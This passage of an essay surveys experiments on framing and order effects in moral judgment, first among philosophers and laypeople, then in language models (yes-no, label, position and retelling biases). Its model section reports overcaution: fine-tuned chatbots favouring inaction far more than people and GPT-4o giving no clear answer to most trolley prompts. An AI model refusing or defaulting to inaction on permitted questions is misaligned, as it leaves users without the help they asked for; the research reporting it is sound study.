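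In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) repeated the test with expert moral philosophers and laypeople. Extra options raised the ratings for pushing, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the laypeople. The study also partly answers Rini's objection, because most moral philosophers know Push, but far fewer are likely to recall an earlier opinion about a version with several other ways to stop the train.

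### Five framing effects at once

The evidence most favourable to philosophers comes from Horvath and Wiegmann, who tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects in one preregistered online experiment. Each participant read five scenarios, always in the same order, and rated a moral claim about each. The researchers expected one set of versions of the scenarios to raise agreement with the claims and the other to lower it.

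Focus uses the story of Carl, the shark and the fisherman. The claim mentions either the swimmers Carl would save or the fisherman he would kill. Prospect is modelled on the disease problem. Accounting tests whether people weigh the same cost differently depending on what they group it with. Perspective is another test of the actor-observer bias. Decoy tests whether people favour an option more when it appears beside a clearly worse one.

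| Scenario | Effect on laypeople | Effect on moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Significant | Not significant |
| Prospect | Significant | Significant |
| Accounting | Significant only on a one-sided test | Significant only on a one-sided test |
| Perspective | Not significant | Not significant |
| Decoy | Significant only on a one-sided test | Significant only on a one-sided test |

Across all five scenarios, the wording significantly affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not significant. When the researchers compared the groups on each scenario, philosophers were less biased on Focus and Prospect. In a comment on their post, Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for multiple comparisons, since running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. Wiegmann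 replied that they had not, and that after a correction the philosophers' advantage would remain significant on Prospect (p = 0.006) but not on Focus. He still expected the Focus result to replicate.

An advantage on Focus would make sense, because philosophers who have read many such stories may find it easier to keep in mind that Carl's act both saves five people and kills one, whichever result the claim mentions. The advantage on Prospect is more puzzling, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found none among 497 philosophers on very similar problems. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the two studies' results differed by chance or because of their materials and participants, but nobody has settled this.

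Horvath and Wiegmann call their result "cold comfort" for the expertise defence, because philosophers could not have worked out in advance which effects they would resist. Wiegmann and Horvath concluded in an earlier version of the paper, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (2020), that philosophers can at best stop worrying about "just a few cases and a few human biases". Everyone in the experiment saw the scenarios in the same order, so it does not change the evidence on order effects. Philosophers may resist some changes of wording better than other people and still judge Switch more harshly after Push.

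### Verdicts outside ethics

Philosophers might have better-trained intuitions about knowledge or language than about right and wrong. Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, distinguish the usual claim that philosophers are immune to irrelevant influences from the claim that they are "informed experts". They compared philosophers with laypeople on six thought experiments from theoretical philosophy. According to Horvath, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly in only three of the six, and their averages fell on opposite sides of the scale in only one. Philosophers also differed from laypeople, but not dramatically, on skills needed to interpret a thought experiment, such as seeing which features of a case are relevant.

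Horvath reports similar results from other parts of philosophy. In a 2012 study by Edouard Machery of the story in which Gödel stole his theorem from Schmidt, 83.9 percent of philosophers of language and 76.9 percent of laypeople gave the answer that most philosophers of language expect, a difference of only seven percentage points. In a 2019 study by Guido Löhr, philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople about versions of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experience they liked. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* quotes research by Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot in which philosophers used language differently from other people but were just as prone to a closely related bias.

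In one clear case, philosophers kept their judgments where other people changed theirs. Leiter Reports' *Is the philosopher's concept of knowledge an outlier?* (2020) reproduces the summary of a study in which laypeople and academics from other fields became much less willing to say that someone knows something after a reminder that the person could be mistaken, while philosophers were unaffected. However, philosophers also judged Gettier cases differently from both other groups, so they may have been applying a stricter or more settled idea of knowledge, which would make the reminder redundant. Whether the possibility of error is relevant to knowledge is also a philosophical question, and if it is relevant, the people who changed their answers were responding to a reason.

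## How many verdicts change, and which ones?

A statistically significant difference between two groups is probably not due to chance, but it may be small, and it does not show how many people would have judged differently if the order or wording had changed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a significant effect of order on Push among about 700 people, although the average rating moved by only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The sceptic's argument depends on how often verdicts change, which requires a different calculation.

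### The minimum number of changed verdicts

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to one of two wordings of a question, and a share *p* give a certain answer under the first wording and a share *q* under the second. The two groups should be alike, so researchers can use each group's answers to estimate roughly how the other would have answered. At least a share |*p* − *q*| of the people would have answered differently under the other wording.

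Both *p* and *q* include the people who would give the answer under both wordings, so subtracting *q* from *p* leaves the share who would give it only under the first wording minus the share who would give it only under the second. The share whose answer depends on the wording is the sum of those two shares, so it cannot be smaller than the difference between them.

On the disease problem and its nuclear counterpart, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32 percent under the "saved" wording. So at least 47 in 100 would have answered differently, and the same percentages allow for as many as 89:

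| What a philosopher would choose | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble under both wordings | 32 | 11 |
| The gamble only under "die" | 47 | 68 |
| The gamble only under "saved" | 0 | 21 |
| The safe programme under both wordings | 21 | 0 |
| **Total whose choice depends on the wording** | **47** | **89** |

The true number is probably closer to 47 than to 89, because 89 would require 21 in 100 philosophers to react to the wording in the opposite way from most people.

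### The maximum share of correct verdicts

If only one programme is right, the percentages also limit how often philosophers can have chosen correctly. If the gamble is right, 79 percent chose correctly under one wording and 32 percent under the other, an average of 55.5 percent if equal numbers saw each. If the safe programme is right, the figures are 21 and 68 percent, and the average is 44.5 percent. Accuracy is therefore at most 55.5 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The error rate is at least 44.5 percent, about the same as the 45 percent that Sinnott-Armstrong gave as an example of too much error.

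This limit disappears if both programmes are permissible, which is plausible because each saves 200 lives on average. In that case, nobody does wrong by picking either one. The 47 in 100 who choose whichever programme is described more attractively are mistaken only if they also believe that their programme is better or that choosing the other would be wrong. The experiments cannot show how many believed this, because participants only chose a programme and did not judge whether each was permissible.

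When researchers ask whether an act is acceptable, "yes" and "no" cannot both be right, so the limit applies again. The next table gives the limit for three earlier results. Lanteri and colleagues asked about Switch and Push, and Haidt and Baron asked about Nick's lie about the car.

| Judgment | Share agreeing in each order | Minimum changed | Maximum correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch is acceptable | 94% and 78% | 16 in 100 | 86% |
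| Pushing the man is acceptable | 46% and 48% | 2 in 100 | 53% |
| The lie to a friend is worse than to a stranger | 88% and 66% | 22 in 100 | 77% |

Push has the lowest maximum, although order hardly affects verdicts on it. People divide almost evenly over it in either order, so nearly half of them must be wrong. A verdict can therefore be mistaken even if order does not change it. Disagreement is a separate reason for doubt, which framing experiments do not measure.

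In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data, the average rating for Push stayed well on the bad side of the scale in both orders, whereas the average for Switch crossed the midpoint. The 0.3 drop for Push need not have changed anyone's verdict, since 30 people in 100 could have moved from 6 to 5 and still thought the act bad. But Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that changes in the strength of an intuition are a problem for moral philosophy even if people keep the same intuition. In reflective equilibrium, for example, a philosopher has to decide whether a verdict is firm enough to overturn an attractive principle.

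### Do most verdicts survive?

Demaree-Cotton used the gap between groups to estimate how many verdicts survive a change of order or wording. If 90 percent of people call an act right under one frame and 20 percent do under another, she estimates a 70 percent chance that a random participant's verdict depends on the frame. That figure is a minimum, since she assumes that nobody moves against the trend. She then collected published experiments on moral judgment and subtracted each gap from 100 to estimate the share of people who would have given the same verdict either way. Across the thirty significant effects, that share ranged from 60 to 96 percent and averaged 80 percent.

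She tentatively suggests that 80 percent is good enough for an intuition to be justified until someone finds a reason against it. She also thinks everyday moral judgments probably do better, because experimenters favour strange and difficult cases.

Demaree-Cotton left out experiments that found no significant effect, which would have raised the average. She also left out those that asked people to choose an option, including the disease problem, because choosing a course of action differs from judging its moral status. Including them would have lowered the average. About half of the thirty effects come from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, so the effects are far from independent. Three of the four lowest figures come from the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues with intermediate cases between Switch and Push. In that experiment, 32 percent said that the agent should not turn the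 trolley in Switch when it came first, and 68 percent said so when it came last. Demaree-Cotton reasonably gives these figures less weight because only 25 people saw each order.

Her 80 percent is the share of people whose verdict stays the same under both wordings, not the share whose verdict is true. Someone whose verdict depends on the wording is right under one wording and wrong under the other, so 20 such people in 100 produce about ten errors if each wording is equally common. The other 80 may be right or wrong. Accuracy could therefore be as high as 90 percent, and only further evidence could show how much lower it is.

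McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton missed many published studies, and that her method conceals differences between people and between kinds of judgment. They conclude from their own 146 experiments that moral judgments are less reliable than she suggests. Yet their estimate of the size of the effects is close to hers, and the dispute is mostly about how much error is tolerable. Their average effect is half a standard deviation. That is a gap of about 20 percentage points in "yes" answers between the two groups, if people's leanings follow a bell curve and people say "yes" when their leaning is above the midpoint between the groups' averages. After their correction for unpublished studies, the gap would be about 9 points.

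Their average is also a poor guide to any particular case. They attribute about 80 percent of the variation among the effects to real differences between studies, not to sampling error. In one of their comparisons, 207 of the 243 effects came from the disease problem or a modified version of it.

The small size of the effects also matters to the dilemma that Kumar and May posed for sweeping arguments against moral beliefs. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) grants that the order of cases is morally irrelevant, but cites Demaree-Cotton's work as evidence that the vast majority of moral beliefs do not depend on order. He regards large effects, such as the one in the disease problem, as outliers, and writes that "wide-ranging critiques need trends". He accepts that narrower arguments can succeed against selected beliefs.

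McDonald and colleagues' data give mixed support to the claim about outliers. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations for the original disease problem and 0.46 for the other scenarios, a fairly small difference. In scenarios where no human lives were at risk, the average was 0.43, based on only 25 effects, which was not significantly less than the 0.51 where lives were at risk. Most of the other scenarios were still variations on the disease story, so the data are better evidence that the effect survives changes to that story than that it extends to moral judgments in general.

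Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparisons between groups cannot by themselves accurately estimate how far framing affects moral judgment, and they tested the same people under different frames. People tested this way may remember their first answer and repeat it, or change their minds for reasons unrelated to the frame, so researchers also need to know how often people change a verdict when the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) describe the stability of moral judgments over time as relatively neglected.

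### Why a modest error rate can matter

McDonald and colleagues think framing would be a problem even if May is right that it changes only a minority of verdicts. If 10 verdicts in 100 are wrong and nobody knows which, the other 90 are also less useful as evidence.

Errors also accumulate when an argument uses several verdicts. If each verdict independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 81 percent for two verdicts and 59 percent for five. Demaree-Cotton considers a similar worry about several frames acting on one verdict. If three independent influences each decided the verdict of 20 people in 100, about half the verdicts would be unaffected. She replies that nobody has studied how such influences combine.

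People sometimes know more about their own risk than the average rate tells them. In Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, 22 in 100 people disapproved of throwing the switch after reading Push. If nobody moved against the trend, 16 of those 22 would have approved had they read Switch first, so there is a 73 percent chance that a disapproving verdict depended on the order, while all 78 who approved would have done so in either order. A person who knows they have just read Push should therefore be much more suspicious of condemning the switch than of approving it. Demaree-Cotton recognizes that the risk depends on the answer, but thinks people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame is influencing them, and so should assume the average. That seems right for wording in general, but less convincing for the trolley cases, where a philosopher can often find out which case their textbook put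 first.

How much error is tolerable also depends on its direction. Demaree-Cotton suggests that people might accept more unreliability if framing only made them stricter about permissible acts and never made them permit wrong ones. Reading Push first lowers approval of Switch, which fits that suggestion. But framing can also make people more permissive. Wiegmann and Meyer raised the share of people who would push the man from 29 to 74 percent by first showing them a version with more options. Erring toward strictness is not always safer, since someone who wrongly refuses to throw the switch lets five people die.

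An average of 20 changed verdicts in 100 could also mean that everyone changes a fifth of their verdicts or that a fifth of people change all of theirs. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere in between, because research outside ethics has found that personal characteristics affect how prone people are to particular effects but make no one immune to all of them.

### Confidence as a guide

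A modest error rate would matter much less if people could tell which of their own verdicts were stable. *On intuitional stability* (Wright, 2010) presents two studies as evidence that intuitions about particular cases are often stable and that people have some introspective awareness of this. If so, a philosopher could use the verdicts they feel sure of and set the rest aside.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are a reason not to rely on this too heavily, since philosophers who reported a stable opinion on the trolley problem shifted as much as the others. The two findings are compatible, because people may know they are unsure of a particular answer and still overestimate how stable their general view is.

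Confidence may also track whether each intuition is stable, rather than whether a person's intuitions are consistent. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, one person can hold several stable intuitions that contradict each other. Someone might prefer the safe programme every time they read "200 people will be saved", and the gamble every time they read "400 people will die". They would correctly sense that each reaction is steady, but this would not warn them that the two conflict.

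A 1998 review of research outside ethics, cited by Demaree-Cotton, also found that framing effects were smaller or absent when people held strong attitudes, as on abortion, or were personally involved. She infers that convictions about plain wrongs should hardly change. This is likely true of extreme cases such as torturing a child, but judgments of Nick's lie show that it is not true of every ordinary wrong.

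### Judgments about what counts

Some intuitionists rest their theory on judgments about which facts count for or against an act, rather than on verdicts about particular acts. W. D. Ross held that it is self-evident, for example, that harming someone counts against an act and that keeping a promise counts for it. People must then weigh these facts to decide what to do, and Ross denied that they can ever know which act is right. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake predicted that judgments about what counts would resist framing effects. He found it hard to imagine anyone, whatever they think about Push, denying that the man's death counts against it.

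Andow tested this prediction on participants recruited online in Britain. In one experiment, 98 people read the disease problem, chose a programme and then rated four statements about what counted for or against the programmes. Under "saved", 66 percent chose the safe programme, compared with about 20 percent under "die". The wording had a significant effect on only one of the four statements. Under "saved", 74 percent agreed that the fate of the other 400 people counted against the safe programme, compared with 92 percent under "die". By the minimum calculation, the wording changed at least 46 in 100 choices and at least 18 in 100 judgments about this reason.

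The results for order are less favourable to Ross. In his clearest version of the question, Andow asked whether the fact that the act would save five people was "at least one moral reason" for it. For Switch, 93 percent agreed when they read it first, compared with 75 percent when they had already read a version of Push. This 18-point gap is slightly larger than the 16-point effect of order on approval of Switch itself in Lanteri and colleagues' experiment. Agreement that the one death was a reason against the act also fell, from 90 to 78 percent. This is hard to explain if Push simply makes people pay more attention to the killing, since agreement should then have risen.

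Andow also found that about one person in five was inconsistent across cases, for example by saying that saving five lives was a reason to act in Switch but not in Push. Between 6 and 40 percent of people, depending on the experiment and the statement, rejected claims that Ross's followers regard as obvious. Andow nevertheless considers the framing effects minor, and concludes that critics now have to show that judgments about moral reasons are seriously unstable. This conclusion favours intuitionists more than the results for Switch justify.

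Some of the dissent may have come from the wording of Andow's questions. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, repeated two of Andow's experiments with clearer wording and found much higher agreement, so some of Andow's participants had probably answered a different question, such as whether the act was right overall. Judgments about which considerations count may therefore be more secure than Andow's figures suggest. But they don't by themselves settle what to do, since two people can agree that five lives count in favour of throwing the switch and one death counts against it, and still disagree about whether to throw it.

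## Do language models shift in the way people do?

Researchers who compare two groups of people can only estimate the minimum number whose verdicts depend on order or wording, because each person can judge Switch for the first time only once. They can ask a language model both versions of a question in separate conversations and count the verdicts that change. The share of verdicts that change is the flip rate, which includes some changes that come from sampling alone.

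Researchers have so far found that models prefer inaction, as people do, but more strongly. Models also change their answers with features that hardly affect people, such as whether "yes" or "no" expresses a given verdict. Most studies vary the wording of a question or the order of its options. Few come close to varying the order of the cases, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with philosophers.

### Inaction and the word "no"

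*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In the first of four studies, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample judged 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in the dilemmas the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would help more people. People show the same tendency, which psychologists call omission bias, but less strongly.

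People and models differed greatly on the group problems. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it required none. For example, if someone hated a job that helps many people, the models would almost always recommend staying.

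The models also had a yes-no bias. Suppose you are in an important meeting when your roommate needs help. If you think you should help, you will answer "yes" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A model that answers "no" to both has recommended neither option. Cheung and colleagues tested for this bias with dilemmas based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked both about doing something and about not doing it. People's answers to the two versions differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

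In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. They concluded that companies introduce or strengthen the biases when they train models to behave as users and developers think a good chatbot should. The comparison covers only one family of models, so other companies' training may have different effects.

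### Labels, positions and rankings

A bias towards an answer's label or position can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed this with the Moral Machine, a set of scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone must decide whom it spares. Takemoto had earlier tested several models on 50,000 such scenarios and reported that their preferences largely matched people's.

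Oh and Demberg repeated this with one of the models, LLaMa2-7B-chat, and got nearly identical results. They then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and kept the scenarios the same. Nearly all the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

A model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences, but it can appear to have them because Takemoto's program did not balance the options. Case 1 spared the larger group about three times as often as the smaller one, so a model that always chose Case 1 would seem to prefer saving more lives, and one that always chose the second option would seem to prefer saving fewer.

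Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested larger models. For Llama 3.1 70B, switching the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 19.8 percent of the answers, and the model gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6 percent of the scenarios. Mistral-7B changed 10 percent of its answers when the two labels swapped places, but 78 percent when the two scenarios did. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label, though a preference for one position fits the figures better.

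They concluded that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but their own figures for Llama 3.1 70B suggest a narrower conclusion. They took scenarios whose options differed in only one respect and checked whether three versions of the prompt produced the same choice. When the choice was between men and women, the three answers failed to agree in 70 percent of scenarios, close to the 75 percent expected from three coin tosses. They failed to agree in only 16 percent when the choice was between people and pets, and in 22 percent when it was between larger and smaller groups. Many people would say there is no reason to prefer saving men or women. Someone who holds this view but must still pick one will also give answers that vary, without having unstable values.

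Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models rank moral principles consistently. They asked five models which of two situations was morally worse, where each situation violated a different one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. They built six sets of the 21 possible pairs, ranging from severe violations to mild ones, and presented each pair in both orders. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all tested with reasoning turned off between January and April 2026.

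Reversing the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons (five models on six sets each). It changed either the ranking of the principles or which pairs prevented the researchers from forming a ranking. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from first place to sixth. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

The figure of 26 in 30 sounds worse than it is, because a ranking changes if even one of its 21 pairs reverses. If each pair reversed independently, a flip rate of about 9 percent would be enough to produce that figure. Some changes were much larger than a single pair, as the Grok example shows, but the overall result is compatible with a model that answers most pairs the same way in either order.

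Some researchers prefer to use human questionnaires unchanged. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet the same questions and options that people had received, and added checks for position and label bias. Identical wording alone does not make the comparison fair, because the same layout can affect models and people differently.

### Retelling the story

Changing how a story is told can affect a model's moral judgment more than changing its details. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had a model rewrite 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's typical language. Persuasive edits added a remark such as "Everyone I talked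 to says I did the right thing". Four other models then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view edits | Flips after persuasive edits | Disagreement among three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
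| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The last column is the noise floor, the share of posts on which three runs of the unedited text did not all agree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts about as often as chance does, but the noise floor is not quite comparable to the rate at which edits change verdicts. If a model gives its less common verdict 10 percent of the time, three runs will disagree 27 percent of the time, while a single new run will differ from the usual verdict only 10 percent of the time. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect beyond chance, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

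The effect of point of view is far too large to be noise. The shift might be partly reasonable, since people who describe their own quarrels tend to favour themselves, and a reader may trust a neutral narrator more. The researchers also adapted the instructions to each kind of narration, so the edits to the story may not account for the whole shift. Two reviewers agreed that the rewriting had kept the moral conflict in all 100 posts they examined.

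Some shifts are harder to defend. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. The researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". His confidence may be unattractive, but it doesn't change what he did, yet three of the four models changed their verdict from no one at fault to the narrator at fault.

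The models changed their verdicts most often where blame was hard to assign. They changed 54.0 percent of verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 8.9 percent of verdicts that the other party was at fault. They also changed their verdicts more often on posts where repeated runs had already produced different ones. This resembles how framing effects shrink when people hold strong attitudes.

Changing how the question was asked affected verdicts at least as much as changing the point of view. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt, a text that comes before the user's message, changed 22.5 percent. Giving the models only the post changed 55.0 percent. Without instructions, the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, and 21 percent of responses contained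 no verdict. Another model sorted these free responses into categories, and when two people sorted a sample, they agreed on only 66 percent. Some of the 55 percent is therefore due to sorting.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares how people and language models respond to the words "at fault" and "responsible". In its stories, a patient whose drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to kidney disease loses a transplant to another patient. Models were much less willing than people to say that the patient was "at fault", but the reasoning models closely matched people when the word was "responsible". People's answers hardly depended on the word. The models' shift is a framing effect only if the two words mean the same thing. Someone can be responsible for a result without being at fault, so the models' answers may reflect a real distinction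 that people ignored.

### The trolley in different words

*A moral Turing test* gave trolley cases to two GPT-3.5 models and reports that, like people, they accepted a sacrifice more readily when it was impersonal, as in Switch, than when it was personal, as in Push. The study calls this a framing effect, but the cases differ in their facts, so the result does not show that the models' verdict on either case shifted.

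Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was much more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five, and asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Their prompt named the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested how much such answers depend on the prompt by giving the original prompt and several variants to four OpenAI models in March 2026, 100 times each. One variant described the case in full, and another asked whether it was "morally permissible" to act.

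| Model | Switch, original prompt | Switch, case described | Switch, "morally permissible" | Push, original prompt | Push, case described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% |

The percentages are the share of answers in favour of the sacrifice. On Switch, the supposed difference between reasoning and other models disappears once the prompt describes the case. Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low figure on the original prompt to refusals, because 69 percent of its responses gave no clear answer. Refusals explain only part of the low figure, because the wording also changed GPT-4o's verdicts. Slightly more than half of its clear answers to the original prompt were "no", compared with none when the prompt described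 the case.

On Push, GPT-4o-mini almost never said that one should push the man, but in 92 percent of its responses it said that pushing him was morally permissible. Himmelreich treats the prompts as equivalent, but a person can consistently hold that an act is permissible and advise against it. The model's answers on Switch are harder to defend, because it answered "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

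The same prompt also produced different results on different days. On 5 March, 30 percent of GPT-4o's answers favoured pulling the lever, and nine days later only 14 percent did, although the model version was the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. Researchers who test two wordings on different days could therefore mistake such a change for a framing effect.

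### Separating a model's stance from its answer word

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) presents a way to measure how much of an answer comes from the form of the question. The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some of them at several levels of reasoning, on twenty moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The models include Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, which are newer than those in the other studies.

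Huang begins with pairs of questions that should receive opposite answers. In the case of Switch, these would be "Do you approve of throwing the switch?" and "Do you oppose throwing the switch?" Let p₊ be the share of answers in favour of throwing the switch when "yes" expresses that verdict, and p₋ the share in favour when "no" expresses it. Two numbers then summarize the pair:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

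b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first question 60 times in 100, and "no" to the second 90 times in 100. Then z = 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5 and b = 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Here z is the model's stance, which runs from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour), and b is its yes-no bias. The bias is negative because the model supports throwing the switch less often when that requires answering "yes".

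The calculation works because a pull towards "no" lowers p₊ and raises p₋. If the model's support would be 75 percent without any pull, and the pull is 15 points, the two shares are 60 and 90 percent. Adding them cancels the pull, and subtracting them gives twice its size. A model with p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.8 has a stance of 0 and a bias of −0.6, so it has no view on the switch and answers "no" to each question 80 percent of the time. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model strongly disapproves.

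We cannot tell from this number what causes the bias. When a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", the word "yes" both comes first and expresses agreement with what the question proposes. To separate the effects of word, position and verdict, Huang also reversed the printed order of the answers and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, each of which stood for each verdict in turn. A word effect is a bias towards a particular word wherever it appears, a position effect is a bias towards a place in the list whatever is printed there, and a verdict effect is a bias towards one kind of verdict, such as agreeing, that remains even when neutral labels express it.

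In the models with the largest apparent yes-no bias, the bias came almost entirely from word and position effects. Several of the newest models had hardly any apparent bias but a large verdict effect. For GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, the apparent bias b was only −0.08, so an evaluator who only reversed the question would have found almost no bias. But the verdict effect was +0.42. Since Huang treats the bias as the sum of its parts, the other effects must have added up to about −0.50.

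#### Why the bias is largest near a tie

The bias also depends on the dilemma. Huang measured each model's stance θ with graded questions that did not ask for a yes or no, and then modelled the two shares with a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Here m is how far the form of the question shifts the model's stance, and s is how gradually the verdict changes as the stance does, so a model with a small s is more decisive. Suppose s is 0.2 and m is −0.2, a shift towards "no". When the model is evenly balanced on a dilemma (θ = 0), p₊ is 27 percent and p₋ is 73 percent, a gap of 46 points. When it strongly favours one side (θ = 1), they are 98 and almost 100 percent. The shift in stance is the same size in both dilemmas, but it has much effect on the verdict only when the model is close to evenly balanced.

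A small average bias can have several causes. Huang found that GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was robust, since it was close to evenly split on 17 of 18 dilemmas and m was still close to zero. Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly split on only three dilemmas, and its small average hid a strong bias towards "no" and a weaker one towards the first option. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data could not show whether it was robust. The same problem affects comparisons with people, because dilemmas that divide people evenly may be easy for a model, and dilemmas that divide a model may be easy for people.

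#### Answers in free text

Huang then removed the fixed answers. The models said in their own words what they would do, and two other models separately classified each response as one verdict, the other, or no clear commitment. Both recorded a clear verdict for 22,471 of the 23,035 responses (97.5 percent), and they never disagreed on which verdict it was. The verdicts also agreed well with the answers to the graded questions, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Huang tested this way.

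These results show that other models can reliably identify the verdict in a free-text answer. They do not show that the verdict would stay the same if the story changed, because Huang kept the dilemmas' text fixed. Huang's models also gave clear answers at a high rate, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a fifth of responses to posts without instructions contained no verdict. Huang asked the models to say what they would do, which may explain the difference.

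### What reasoning changes

Reasoning models also flip their verdicts, even though they can compare the wordings and notice that an answer's position is irrelevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent across o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. They note that this is far above the 12.4 percent average for edited stories among the other models. But the 19.4 percent comes from a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, which included more of the verdicts that flip easily, while the 12.4 percent comes from the full set of posts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reasoning made the models less stable.

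They also examined the written reasoning of the three models that reveal it. In 45.8 percent of cases, the model checked or reconsidered its conclusion. When it did so under all three ways of asking, the verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it did so under none of them. Different models tended to recheck the same posts, which suggests that difficult posts lead to both rechecking and disagreement, so the rechecking probably did not cause the disagreement.

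Huang found that reasoning reduced some effects but not others. Among models that reasoned at length, the apparent yes-no bias moved towards zero by 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. For Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the effect of the word itself. For GPT-5.4-mini, the bias rose from 0.01 to 0.19 with some reasoning, then fell to 0.11 with more. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, while the hidden verdict effect fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

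Language models may not reason even when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5 percent of calls, and Sonnet 5 on 99.1 percent. The "reasoning" and "no reasoning" conditions in a study may therefore be almost identical, and readers can't tell unless the study reports how much reasoning the models did.

The trolley results are just as mixed. In Himmelreich's data, the two reasoning models were stable on Switch across all the prompts, but on Push they were less stable than GPT-4o, which rejected pushing under every wording. Hosseini and colleagues found that reasoning also had mixed effects on how closely models matched people. For most model families, it brought judgments of patients' responsibility closer to people's, but not decisions about who should get the kidney. Most people gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed their own health, while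 the models tended to choose at random.

### Judging one case after another

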